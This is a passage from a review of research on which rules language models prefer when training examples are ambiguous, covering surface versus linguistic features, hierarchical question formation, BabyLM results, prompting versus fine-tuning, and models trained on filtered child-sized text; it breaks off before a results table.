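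The models may have favored linguistic features over length so often because length is harder for them to detect than the other surface features. In later experiments with the benchmark, *More Room for Language* (2024) found that length was generally the hardest surface feature to detect and irregular verbs the easiest linguistic one. RoBERTa receives text in pieces that can be shorter than a word, so it can't count words just by counting pieces.

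### How much the amount of text explains

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early in pretraining but need far more text to learn to prefer them. The evidence for this is stronger at some amounts of text than at others.

The nine models pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion words give the most controlled comparison. They have the same design, 125 million weights each and the same mixture of training text, and those with 1 billion words needed fewer inoculation sentences. The 10- and 100-million-word models switched within the same range of inoculation, which is too coarse to separate them, but Warstadt and colleagues report that scores on individual tasks rose with the amount of pretraining text at the same share of inoculation sentences. The 1-million-word models had only 45 million weights, so their weaker preference could come partly from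 their size.

The 30-billion-word result comes from a single model, RoBERTa-base. Its training data included news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books, and its developers used different training settings. Any of these differences, as well as the amount of text, could explain its stronger preference. Yang and Park later found that small transformers pretrained on identical data with different seeds can generalize very differently, so a second RoBERTa-base might not have given the same scores. The experiment suggests that this kind of model develops a linguistic preference somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, but one model cannot establish a threshold.

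Excluding models that failed the control tasks creates another problem. Models with little pretraining often failed on adjectives and the control construction, so their overall results come mostly from the other two linguistic features, while the larger models' results cover all four.

The inoculation results also have two possible explanations. A model that needs fewer examples may prefer linguistic rules more strongly, or it may learn linguistic features faster from any examples. The control tasks cannot separate these explanations because they measure only how well a model detects a feature after thousands of examples, not how quickly it learned to.

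### How easily a model can extract a feature

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at about the same time, focused on speed of learning. It proposed that a model's choice between two features depends on how easily the model can extract each one and how much the training data count against the rival feature.

They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the sentences. The calculation proceeds in blocks. A classifier trains on the labels sent so far and assigns probabilities to the labels in the next block. A label that it gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability ½ costs one bit and a label with probability 0.99 costs about 0.01. The classifier then trains on the new block as well, and the process repeats.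 If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier becomes accurate after a few blocks and the total stays low. Lovering and colleagues compared two features by dividing one total by the other:

relative extractability = (bits for the rival feature) / (bits for the intended feature)

A value above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

They first tried this on a small recurrent network that classified lists of ten numbers. The rival feature was always whether the list contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, the two were about equally easy, with a ratio of 1.26, and the network learned the intended rule perfectly even when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the rival. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed even when a large share of the examples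 contradicted the rival.

Next, they fine-tuned pretrained models to recognize grammatical sentences in 20 datasets. The intended rules concerned subject-verb agreement, negative polarity and sentences with a missing object, such as *I know what you recognized*. The rivals included sentence length, particular words and the tense of a verb. For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model classified almost perfectly. They then calculated the rank correlation between this share and relative extractability, which would be −1 if easier intended features always needed less evidence:

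| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

Models could learn the intended rule from fully ambiguous data when the intended feature was easier to extract than its rival. BERT and T5 could learn every intended rule when the rival was absent, so here too a model could rely on an easier feature instead of another it was able to use.

These results offer a simpler account of what pretraining does. Warstadt and colleagues say that models first learn to represent linguistic features and then learn which features matter. If models generally use whichever feature is easier to extract, pretraining could change their preference just by making linguistic features easier to extract. A model can pass the control tasks for two features even if one takes a hundred examples to learn and the other takes thousands. The preference would then change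 late, when a linguistic feature becomes as easy to extract as its rival.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that ease of extraction causes the preference. One could test this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract and seeing whether its preference changes. Part of the correlation may also come from how they measured ease of extraction. For the natural sentences, they estimated how easy the intended feature was to extract by training the model to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the rival. The model has to learn the same distinction in the main experiment, so the measures of ease and preference both partly reflect how quickly it does so.

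Other experiments support the idea that networks generally tend to use easier features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when an easy and a hard feature both predicted a label well, classifiers built on a trained network relied strongly on the easy one, even though the network had learned both. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers used them about equally. The amount of training data can also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares neural networks with an ideal learner that chooses the shortest description of its data. As the dataset grows, this learner switches abruptly from one feature to another. The features the networks relied on also changed with the amount of data, but gradually.

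### The BabyLM Challenge

The 2023 BabyLM Challenge tested many more models on the benchmark. Competitors pretrained language models on no more text than a child might encounter, and the main tracks allowed 10 million or 100 million words. The organizers announced the benchmark only two weeks before the deadline for results, so that the competition would not reward models fitted too closely to the tests already public. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

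The organizers used six of the ambiguous tasks and five control tasks. They left out length and capitalization, the surface features that had influenced models least and most in 2020. They also removed sentences with words that were rare or missing in the 10-million-word training text, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Two of the best entries were ELC-BERT, in which each layer can choose how much to use the output of every earlier layer, and Contextualizer, which trained on many different combinations of passages from its text. Both used 100 million words. For comparison, the organizers tested RoBERTa-base and Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. The linguistic bias scores were:

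| Linguistic feature | Surface feature | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction | Contains *the* | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction | *the* before *a* | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in *-ing* | Contains *the* | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb in *-ing* | *the* before *a* | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
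| Adjective | Contains *the* | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Adjective | *the* before *a* | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| **Average** | | **−0.24** | **−0.37** | **0.10** | **0.24** |

The organizers' overall ranking lists higher averages, such as 0.47 for ELC-BERT and 0.24 for RoBERTa-base, but these appear to include the control tasks, where a high score does not measure preference.

Llama 2 had a lower average score than two models trained on a tiny fraction of its text, so the amount of pretraining text alone does not determine which rule a model prefers. Llama 2 followed the surface rule almost every time on one task and the linguistic rule almost every time on another. It differs from the other models in design and training objective, so its score does not rule out a benefit from more text. In the competition, models trained on 100 million words generally scored higher than comparable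 models trained on 10 million.

A model can also train for a long time on a small amount of text. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words over 450 times, and the organizers estimate that it processed about as many examples as BERT. Its high scores may come as much from this repetition as from its design.

RoBERTa-base's score of −0.95 on the task about the main verb and *the* is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which the same model usually followed the linguistic rule when the competing rule was based on the presence of *the*. The filtered training set for this task was smaller, with about 7,300 sentences, and the organizers used their own fine-tuning settings. Either change could have affected the score. If such changes can reverse a model's preference, that preference depends on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the pretrained model.

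ELC-BERT's results also show why small differences in a ranking based on single runs mean little. In *Not all layers are equally as important*, Charpentier and Samuel (2023) fine-tuned their model several times and obtained an average score of −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the organizers' table gives 0.10. They set aside some of the training sentences in these runs to choose settings, which may explain part of the gap. The design on which they based ELC-BERT scored −0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They call the comparison between the two models "unclear" because of the large variation, although a closer statistical test favored ELC-BERT.

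The gap between representing a feature and preferring it was more stable. *Mini Minds* (2023), another entry in the competition, reports scores above 0.9 on most control tasks and lower scores on the ambiguous ones, except for the control construction.

The competition later dropped the benchmark. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) does not include it among the tasks for the following year, and it is also absent from the official 2026 tasks described in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). The competition results therefore don't show whether models more recent than Llama 2 would favor the linguistic rules.

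## Pretrained models given ambiguous examples by fine-tuning or in the prompt

BERT and RoBERTa only had to label sentences, and a model can sometimes recognize an ungrammatical question from one unusual pair of neighboring words. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) had pretrained models write the question instead. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, most of these models followed the hierarchical rule, while networks without pretraining followed the linear one. Later studies put the ambiguous examples in a prompt, without changing any weights, and the results varied much more between models.

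### Questions and passives in two languages

Mueller and colleagues tested T5 and BART, both trained on English text, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. All four are encoder-decoder transformers pretrained to repair damaged text. T5 produces only the missing stretches of words, while BART reproduces the whole passage.

The models learned to form questions and passives from 100,000 examples per task, about half of which were copies. As in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the copies included the sentence types missing from the transformed examples. The English test questions paired a positive auxiliary with a negative one, such as *has* and *hasn't*, so that the two would differ. German negation doesn't move with the auxiliary, so the German sentences paired *haben* ("have") with *können* ("can").

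In the passive task, the intended rule moves the object to the front, turning *Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail* into *Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns*. The rival rule moves the second noun phrase instead, which gives *My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses*.

The table shows how often, on average, each model moved the correct auxiliary or object in the withheld sentences:

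| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

Every model got at least 93% of the ordinary test sentences completely right. When the networks without pretraining moved the wrong word, they nearly always followed the linear rule.

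The main exception among the pretrained models was mBART on English questions. Its accuracy started high and then varied widely during fine-tuning, with a maximum above 90%, so its 59% average does not reflect a steady preference.

The networks without pretraining had only one layer, so the pretrained models' greater size could also have explained the difference. To check, Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the same large networks for up to 500 passes through the data. These networks' best scores were between 38% and 50% on questions and between 25% and 50% on passives. They did not consistently follow either rule, so size alone could not explain the difference. Ahuja and colleagues later changed the training objective and got transformers to learn the hierarchical rule without pretraining, so pretraining is not the only way to produce the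 preference.

The pretrained models' remaining errors were mostly in the rest of the sentence. In questions, they often put the right auxiliary in front but also left it in its old place. In passives, they dropped phrases, turning *My yaks below the unicorns comforted the orangutans* into *The orangutans were comforted by my yaks*.

Mueller and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 to transform English sentences but only to copy German ones, then asked it for German questions and passives. In questions, it almost always moved the correct auxiliary. In passives, it moved the correct object but then followed the English procedure, as in *Meinen Kater bei ihrem Molch was verwirrten by die Esel*. The first noun phrase keeps the form of an object, and *was* and *by* are English words. A model that had linked active sentences to a general idea of the passive should have produced a German passive. mT5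 seems instead to have learned a series of steps, which it applied to the right phrases even in German, where it had no examples of the task.

### What the pretraining text contained

A model's pretraining text may already contain examples that show which rule is correct. To check this for mT5, Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from its pretraining text for statements next to their matching questions, with at least two different auxiliaries. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule.

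They then estimated how many disambiguating pairs mT5 might have seen in total. About 4.5 sentences in 1,000 had an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject. If this is independent of whether a sentence has a matching question beside it, the expected number among mT5's roughly 3.78 billion English sentences is

(13 / 118.3 million) × 0.0045 × 3.78 billion ≈ 2

So mT5 is unlikely to have learned the transformation by memorizing examples of it. But the search did not count questions without a matching statement, such as *Is the man who is tall in the other room?*, which are also direct positive evidence. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen sentences with the same structure, but doubt that the models were only imitating them, because the outputs were often ungrammatical and because a model has to choose the first word before producing the rest. Their experiment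 shows that pretraining on ordinary text can create a hierarchical preference, but not whether the text has to contain direct evidence for the rule.

Yamaguchi and colleagues controlled how much evidence for the hierarchical agreement rule appeared in pretraining. They pretrained small transformers on 50 million tokens of one language. For some models, half of this text came from a version enriched with sentences that favor the rule, while for the others it contained no such sentences. They then continued training the models on English text from which they had removed sentences of this kind.

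When the first language was also English, the enriched text raised accuracy on artificial agreement sentences from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 percentage points when the first language was German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Transfer failed even from English to English when the researchers gave the two texts separate token codes, so that they had no tokens in common. What the models transferred was therefore tied to familiar tokens. This need not conflict with mT5's success in German, since mT5 was pretrained on far more text, in both languages, with one shared vocabulary.

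### Depth, amount of text and genre

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which features of pretraining produce the preference. They began with versions of T5 that other researchers had pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text, and fine-tuned them on the English tasks from the 2022 study. Models with more weights tended to be more accurate, but the rank correlation was only 0.58 for auxiliaries in questions and 0.43 for objects in passives.

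The number of layers mattered more than total size. Mueller and Linzen changed one dimension of the network at a time and fitted a line relating the share of completely correct sentences to the number of weights. The slope was 0.70 when the extra weights came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider processing units within each layer, and 0.13 when they came from longer lists of numbers for each word. A wide model with four layers in its encoder and four in its decoder had more weights than a narrow one with twelve in each, but did about as well on questions and significantly worse on passives.

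Next, they pretrained their own models on 5 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed speech to children, or on 10 million words of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's sentences are longer, so the two texts had similar numbers of sentences. The scores are for the first auxiliary in the withheld questions:

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
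| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Training on speech to children gave the higher score in every design. Adding layers helped up to eight and made little difference after that. Widening the eight-layer models raised the score at first and then lowered it. The widest, with 268 million weights, scored 57% after training on speech to children, compared with 73% for a model with 75 million.

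Mueller and Linzen then varied the amount of pretraining text. The eight-layer model passed 50% on questions after pretraining on 5 million words of speech to children. To reach the same level with other text, it needed 100 million words of web text or Simple Wikipedia (an edition in easier English), or 1 billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. RoBERTa had needed more than 1 billion words to favor linguistic features with any regularity, although its tasks were different. Passives were much easier, and the eight-layer model scored at least 98% on them with 100 million words of either web text or Wikipedia.

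Mueller and Linzen suggest that simple language helps because the same words recur in more contexts and short sentences make the structure clearer. Adults also ask children many questions, while encyclopedias contain few, so speech to children may give models more examples of the construction in the test. The questions can't be the whole explanation, since Simple Wikipedia also worked better than ordinary Wikipedia.

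Some details of the training make the exact amounts uncertain. Mueller and Linzen chose the length of pretraining by checking when the models trained on speech to children did best on these same tasks, and used that length for Wikipedia too. Models trained on 1 billion words also processed eight times as many examples per step as the others, so they received more training as well as more varied text. Scores did not always rise with the amount of text either, as the eight-layer design scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia but 27% after 100 million. Each model was pretrained only once, so this drop could be due to the pretraining seed, which Yang and Park later found can matter a great deal.

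Adding the 5 million words of speech to children to a larger text did not help either. The score went from 67% to 60% when the larger text was 100 million words of web text, and from 27% to 20% when it was the same amount of Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen do not count either change as significant. They propose pretraining on the simple text first and the rest afterwards, but they did not test this.

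Later work makes the advantage of training on speech to children look less general. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on equal amounts of CHILDES and Wikipedia text, and the CHILDES models did worse on syntax in most cases. The two results are compatible, because a model can do worse on syntax overall and still be more likely to learn the hierarchical rule for questions after fine-tuning.

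### Two features and sixteen examples

A large language model can also pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. This is called in-context learning. The user writes a few examples with their answers, then a new example without one, and the model supplies the missing answer. The model's weights don't change, so any preference between two rules comes from earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

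Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts from sixteen examples whose labels two features explained equally well. In one prompt, positive movie reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could depend on the reviewer's opinion or on the subject of the review. The label the model gives a positive restaurant review shows which feature it is using.

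The researchers took examples from five datasets and treated each dataset's original label as the default feature. They paired this feature with alternatives such as text length, capital letters, final punctuation or the presence of a particular word. Each feature's score was the share of disambiguating examples that the model labeled according to that feature, so the two scores add up to 100%.

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two OpenAI models. One was davinci, the original GPT-3. The other was text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. With the uninformative labels 0 and 1, the models followed the default feature this often:

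| Default feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | 89% | 97% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 32% | 66% |
| Whether the answer to a question is yes | 38% | 73% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 46% | 46% |

When classifying reviews, davinci and text-davinci-002 both relied much more on the opinion expressed than on features such as length. On pairs of texts, davinci more often used the alternative feature, while text-davinci-002 more often used the default one. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction training may have included similar tasks, in which case its preference would partly come from familiarity with them.

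### Changing the preference

Si and colleagues tried four ways of getting a model to use a chosen feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful ones such as *short* and *long*, stated the task in an instruction, added a sentence after each example explaining its label, or replaced eight of the sixteen examples with ones whose labels fit only the chosen feature.

Instructions hardly affected davinci, changing its average score by less than 3 percentage points. Meaningful labels, explanations and disambiguating examples each raised it by between 12 and 19 points. All four methods worked on average for text-davinci-002, but the averages conceal large differences between features. The table shows how often this model followed the alternative feature when the prompt was meant to favor it:

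| Alternative feature | Original prompt | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie or restaurant review | 8% | over 99% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Length of the review | 1% | 72% | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Final punctuation of the review | 1% | 3% | about 15% | about 50% | 2% |
| First word of the question (*is* or *do*) | 20% | nearly 100% | 17% | 61% | 31% |

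Eight disambiguating examples out of the sixteen in the prompt made the model switch from classifying by opinion to classifying by subject matter, but they had almost no effect when the alternative was punctuation. By contrast, Warstadt and colleagues changed which feature RoBERTa-base used on one task by adding ten disambiguating sentences to a fine-tuning set of 10,000. The comparison is rough because the features differed, but it suggests that a prompt can contain clear evidence against a rule without changing the model's answers.

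Naming the feature in the labels worked far better than showing examples of it on the task about the first word of a question. Si and colleagues connect this to the theory that in-context learning is partly identifying a task the model already knows, rather than learning a new relation between inputs and labels.

Some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability rather than a preference. Si and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble recognizing features such as word overlap between two sentences, but they did not run control experiments to check this.

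### Syntax from eight examples

In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) prompted ten models with eight ambiguous examples of either question formation or tense reinflection, then tested each model on 100 ordinary sentences and 100 disambiguating ones per task. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2.

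All the models except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on disambiguating sentences varied widely. Size did not explain the variation. CodeLlama, a 34-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with extra training on program code, did significantly better than the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on questions and about equally well on tense. The best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models was code-davinci-002. The researchers estimated that about 20% of its pretraining text was code.

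Mueller and colleagues conclude that training on code improves generalization. Programs have nested structures and often refer back to much earlier parts, so they could encourage a model to track structure in sentences. But the models differed in other ways. CodeLlama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and the version tested had also learned to follow instructions. OpenAI had not published the size or training data of most of its models. A firm conclusion would require two models that differ only in whether their training text included code.

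Training after pretraining may also have affected the results. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. text-davinci-003 did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models on ordinary sentences but consistently worse than code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 on the disambiguating ones. Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

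When the models got questions wrong, they tended to move whichever auxiliary was not negative instead of following the linear rule. From *The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak*, this produces *Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?*, which is grammatical but loses the negation. Half the verbs in the prompt's examples were negative, so moving the positive auxiliary did not fit them. Mueller and colleagues think the models favored positive auxiliaries because questions more often begin with them. The test set has equal numbers of positive and negative main auxiliaries, so a model that always moved the positive one would score about 50%. On tense, most errors did follow the linear rule and made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

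The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show intermediate reasoning and the model writes its own before answering. One version described the parts of the sentence in words, and another stored them in program variables such as *main_subject*. On the question task, chain-of-thought prompting tended to improve accuracy on ordinary sentences but not on disambiguating ones. On the tense task, the code version lowered accuracy only on disambiguating sentences, while the version in words lowered it on both kinds.

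With the code version, code-davinci-002 and GPT-4 both reached 97% on disambiguating sentences. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the variable names with nonsense words, code-davinci-002 fell to 76%, which suggests it had been using information in the names, while GPT-4 scored 96%. A prompt that labels the main subject already points to the hierarchical rule, so these scores don't measure which rule a model would choose from ambiguous examples alone.

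A different task did not support the idea that training on code helps. The models saw eight examples from an ordinary dataset, then judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, *The actor near the doctor danced* contains *the doctor danced* but does not imply it. Llama 2 correctly rejected 68% of such false inferences and CodeLlama 69%, while GPT-3 rejected 82% and code-davinci-002 81%. When GPT-3 first described the sentences in words, it answered yes almost every time, accepting 99% of the valid inferences and rejecting 2% of the false ones.

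### The same examples by both routes

In fine-tuning studies, deeper and often larger models were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule. Mueller and colleagues did not find this pattern when they put the examples in prompts. But their work also differed from the fine-tuning studies in the models, the number of examples and the developers' training methods, so the switch from fine-tuning to prompts may not explain the different results.

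In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences by giving the same models the same examples by fine-tuning and in the prompt. They used 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. The examples were strings from artificial languages with nested structure, in which one rule might expand a symbol into *3 1* or *1 2 3*. They fine-tuned on 1 to 1,024 strings and put as many as fit in the prompt, with no instructions.

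To test whether a model had learned the language, the researchers compared its loss on correct strings, which should be lower, with its loss on strings that contained a single error. Fine-tuning did better than prompting for most models on new strings from the same language. When the researchers changed rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the language closest to the original.

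Ghosh and colleagues compared inductive biases by calculating how similarly the two methods ranked the difficulty of test strings. If aᵢ is the loss on string i after fine-tuning, bᵢ is the loss with examples in the prompt, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of losses rise and fall together exactly. The measured correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The two methods therefore gave similar patterns of loss while the models had only partly learned the language, and less similar ones as the models learned it better.

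This is a looser measure of bias than an ambiguous-data experiment. A high correlation doesn't identify the rule either method produced, and some strings may be harder to predict under any rule. Both methods start from the same pretrained model, which could account for much of the similarity when there are few examples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will learn the same rule from a long fine-tuning set as from a short prompt.

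The choice of symbols affected prompting more than fine-tuning. In one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, prompting worked worst when the strings used tokens that were rare in its pretraining data, even though the grammar was the same. A model can therefore fail to learn a rule from a prompt either because it prefers another rule or because the symbols are unfamiliar.

### Ambiguous prompts on newer models

Researchers have continued to use ambiguous prompts, but mainly to study how models use the examples in them. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), some examples fit both the intended task and simple copying. For instance, the pair *Paris → Paris* would fit both capitalizing a word and copying it. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, still performed the intended task 95% of the time when seven of ten examples were ambiguous. It relied on the other three. When the researchers replaced the model's internal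 activity at those three examples with activity from prompts containing only ambiguous examples, accuracy fell almost to zero. Doing the same at the ambiguous examples had little effect. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) used two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one to test whether the model attends to the informative examples.

The most recent comparison, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), used two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion weights. The models had to infer a relation from pairs, such as a company and a person connected with it. They were less accurate when the pairs fit several relations than when they fit only one. This gap generally widened as the researchers added more pairs, so extra ambiguous examples did not make up for the lack of informative ones.

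None of these studies tested whether a model follows a linear or a hierarchical rule when its examples fit both, and there appears to be no published test of this kind that puts the examples in the prompt of a model released in 2025 or 2026. The scores on English syntax and on competing features such as opinion and punctuation therefore describe only models from 2023 or earlier.

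## Language models trained on child-sized text with the telling sentences removed

The models in those studies were pretrained on far more text than any child hears, and nobody knew exactly which sentences it contained. Researchers can avoid both problems by pretraining their own model on a child-sized amount of text after deleting the direct positive evidence for a rule. The remaining text is ordinary language that is ambiguous about the rule, though it may contain indirect evidence, such as other constructions that depend on phrase structure. In the largest experiment of this kind, transformers improved on some constructions as the amount of text grew, but their preference for correct yes/no questions stayed close to chance.

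### Eight and a half million words of speech

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CHILDES, the transcribed speech to children that Mueller and Linzen also used. Nearly all the yes/no questions in ordinary speech already fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule, so the researchers did not delete the sentences that would distinguish the two. The training set left out the children's own words and came to about 8.5 million words. By one estimate, American children hear 10 to 33 million words by the age of three.

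The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word, with ten random seeds each. Both predicted new transcripts better than a 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four words. On each of 24 other tests of English grammar, most runs scored above 90%.

To test the networks on questions, the researchers started from statements such as *The dog who has seen a boy did try*. They made six questions from each by putting either auxiliary at the front and deleting the first auxiliary (here *has*), the main one (*did*) or neither from its original place. The table shows how often the networks gave each type the highest probability of the six.

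| Question | Auxiliary in front | Auxiliary deleted | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? (correct) | main | main | 12% | 6% |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | main | none | 14% | 21% |
| Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | main | first | 14% | 16% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | first | main | 39% | 31% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | first | none | 20% | 25% |
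| Has the dog who seen a boy did try? (linear rule) | first | first | 1% | 1% |

The correct question ranked first less often than the 17% expected from guessing, so the networks had clearly not learned the hierarchical rule. The evidence that they had learned the linear rule is weaker. A question with the first auxiliary in front ranked first 60% of the time for LSTMs and 57% for transformers, where guessing would give 50%. The question that the linear rule produces almost never ranked first. Yedetore and colleagues point out that over 70% of the networks' choices depended at least partly on word order, but guessing would give 67%, because four of the six options do.

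### Networks that had to write the question

The hierarchical rule relates a question to a statement, but the six-way test used only questions. In another experiment, Yedetore and colleagues extracted the yes/no questions from a parsed part of CHILDES and reconstructed the statement corresponding to each one. They trained networks on 10,870 of these pairs to follow each statement with its question. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first learned to predict the next word in the CHILDES transcripts.

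On new pairs from the same source, LSTMs produced the whole question correctly 68% of the time without the earlier training and 66% with it. Transformers did so 87% of the time without it and 93% with it. The first word was nearly always right.

The researchers then gave the networks artificial statements in which the main auxiliary comes second, such as *a boy who is playing can try*. The networks rarely produced the complete correct question, and the first word of their questions followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Earlier training on the transcripts made LSTMs slightly more hierarchical but transformers less hierarchical, so a wider range of sentences did not reliably help.

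Mueller and Linzen's eight-layer model, by contrast, moved the correct auxiliary to the front 73% of the time after being pretrained on similar speech and then fine-tuned. It had a different design and pretraining objective, and its fine-tuning set was about nine times as large. That set also included statements for the model to copy whose subjects contained relative clauses. Qin and colleagues later found that such statements could lead networks to the hierarchical rule, and the questions in CHILDES provide little of this help.

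The networks' answers also depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained. With some pairs, the networks usually moved the first auxiliary. With others, they usually began the question with the same auxiliary wherever it stood in the statement, or with one that was not in the statement at all. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that an account of how children learn must explain why they avoid both these word-specific rules and the linear rule.

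### Why a preferred sentence is weaker evidence than a produced question

Most studies of models trained on natural text compare two sentences, called a minimal pair, so they test the correct rule against only one alternative. In the six-way test, LSTMs ranked the correct question first 12% of the time and the linear rule's question first 1% of the time. For transformers, the figures were 6% and 1%. A test with only those two questions would probably have made the networks look as if they had learned the hierarchical rule, even though they usually ranked another wrong question above both.

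A model can also score the right sentence higher because its neighboring words occur together more often. In 2008, Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues showed that statistics of short word sequences, which don't represent phrase structure, can still favor the hierarchical question over the linear one.

A question on its own does not show how a model would form it. *Did the boy who did see the person laugh?* is the correct question for *The boy who did see the person did laugh*. But a model could also derive it from *The boy who did see the person can laugh*, by copying the first auxiliary to the front and deleting the main one.

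A model that has to turn a statement into a question can choose any word in its vocabulary at each step, so it has almost no chance of guessing the right question. Its errors are also evidence of which rule it followed. Experimenters often score only the first word of the question, which loses some of these advantages. Yedetore and colleagues regard success on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for human-like learning, so failures support firmer conclusions than successes.

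### Four constructions in POSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues used filtered, child-sized text in POSH-Bench, a set of training texts and tests named after the poverty of the stimulus hypothesis. Three of the texts contain 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range that spans common estimates of how much children hear by the age of five. A fourth, with 100 million words, represents early adolescence. In the three smaller texts, about three quarters of the words come from speech, including film subtitles and conversations between adults. The rest come from stories, books and encyclopedia articles in simple English.

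The tests cover four constructions that linguists have used in arguments for innate grammar:

| Construction | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
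| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, such as the phrase beginning with *after* in the table. Binding determines which noun a word like *herself* can refer to. The *wanna* test is about when *want to* can be shortened. English speakers can say *Who do you wanna kiss?*, but they cannot shorten *want to* in *Who do you want to laugh?*, where *who* is the person laughing.

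The four constructions have nine subtypes between them, each with 500 minimal pairs. The researchers scored the pairs by perplexity, and guessing gives 50%.

To remove direct evidence about questions, the researchers deleted every question with a relative clause on its subject, which was 0.22% of sentences. For binding, they deleted every sentence in which a word like *herself* follows at least two nouns or pronouns, another 0.067%. They chose broad rules that also deleted some harmless sentences, so these percentages probably overstate how common direct evidence is. They then checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences for each construction by hand and found no direct evidence about questions and six cases for binding.

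They identified no direct positive evidence for islands or *wanna*, so the filter had nothing specific to remove for either. To measure the filter's effect, they also made texts of the same size with direct evidence restored at its natural rate.

### What improved with more text

The table gives the percentage of pairs that transformers got right, averaged over three seeds. It also includes a 5-gram model and GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The 100-million-word text and GPT-2's training text were unfiltered.

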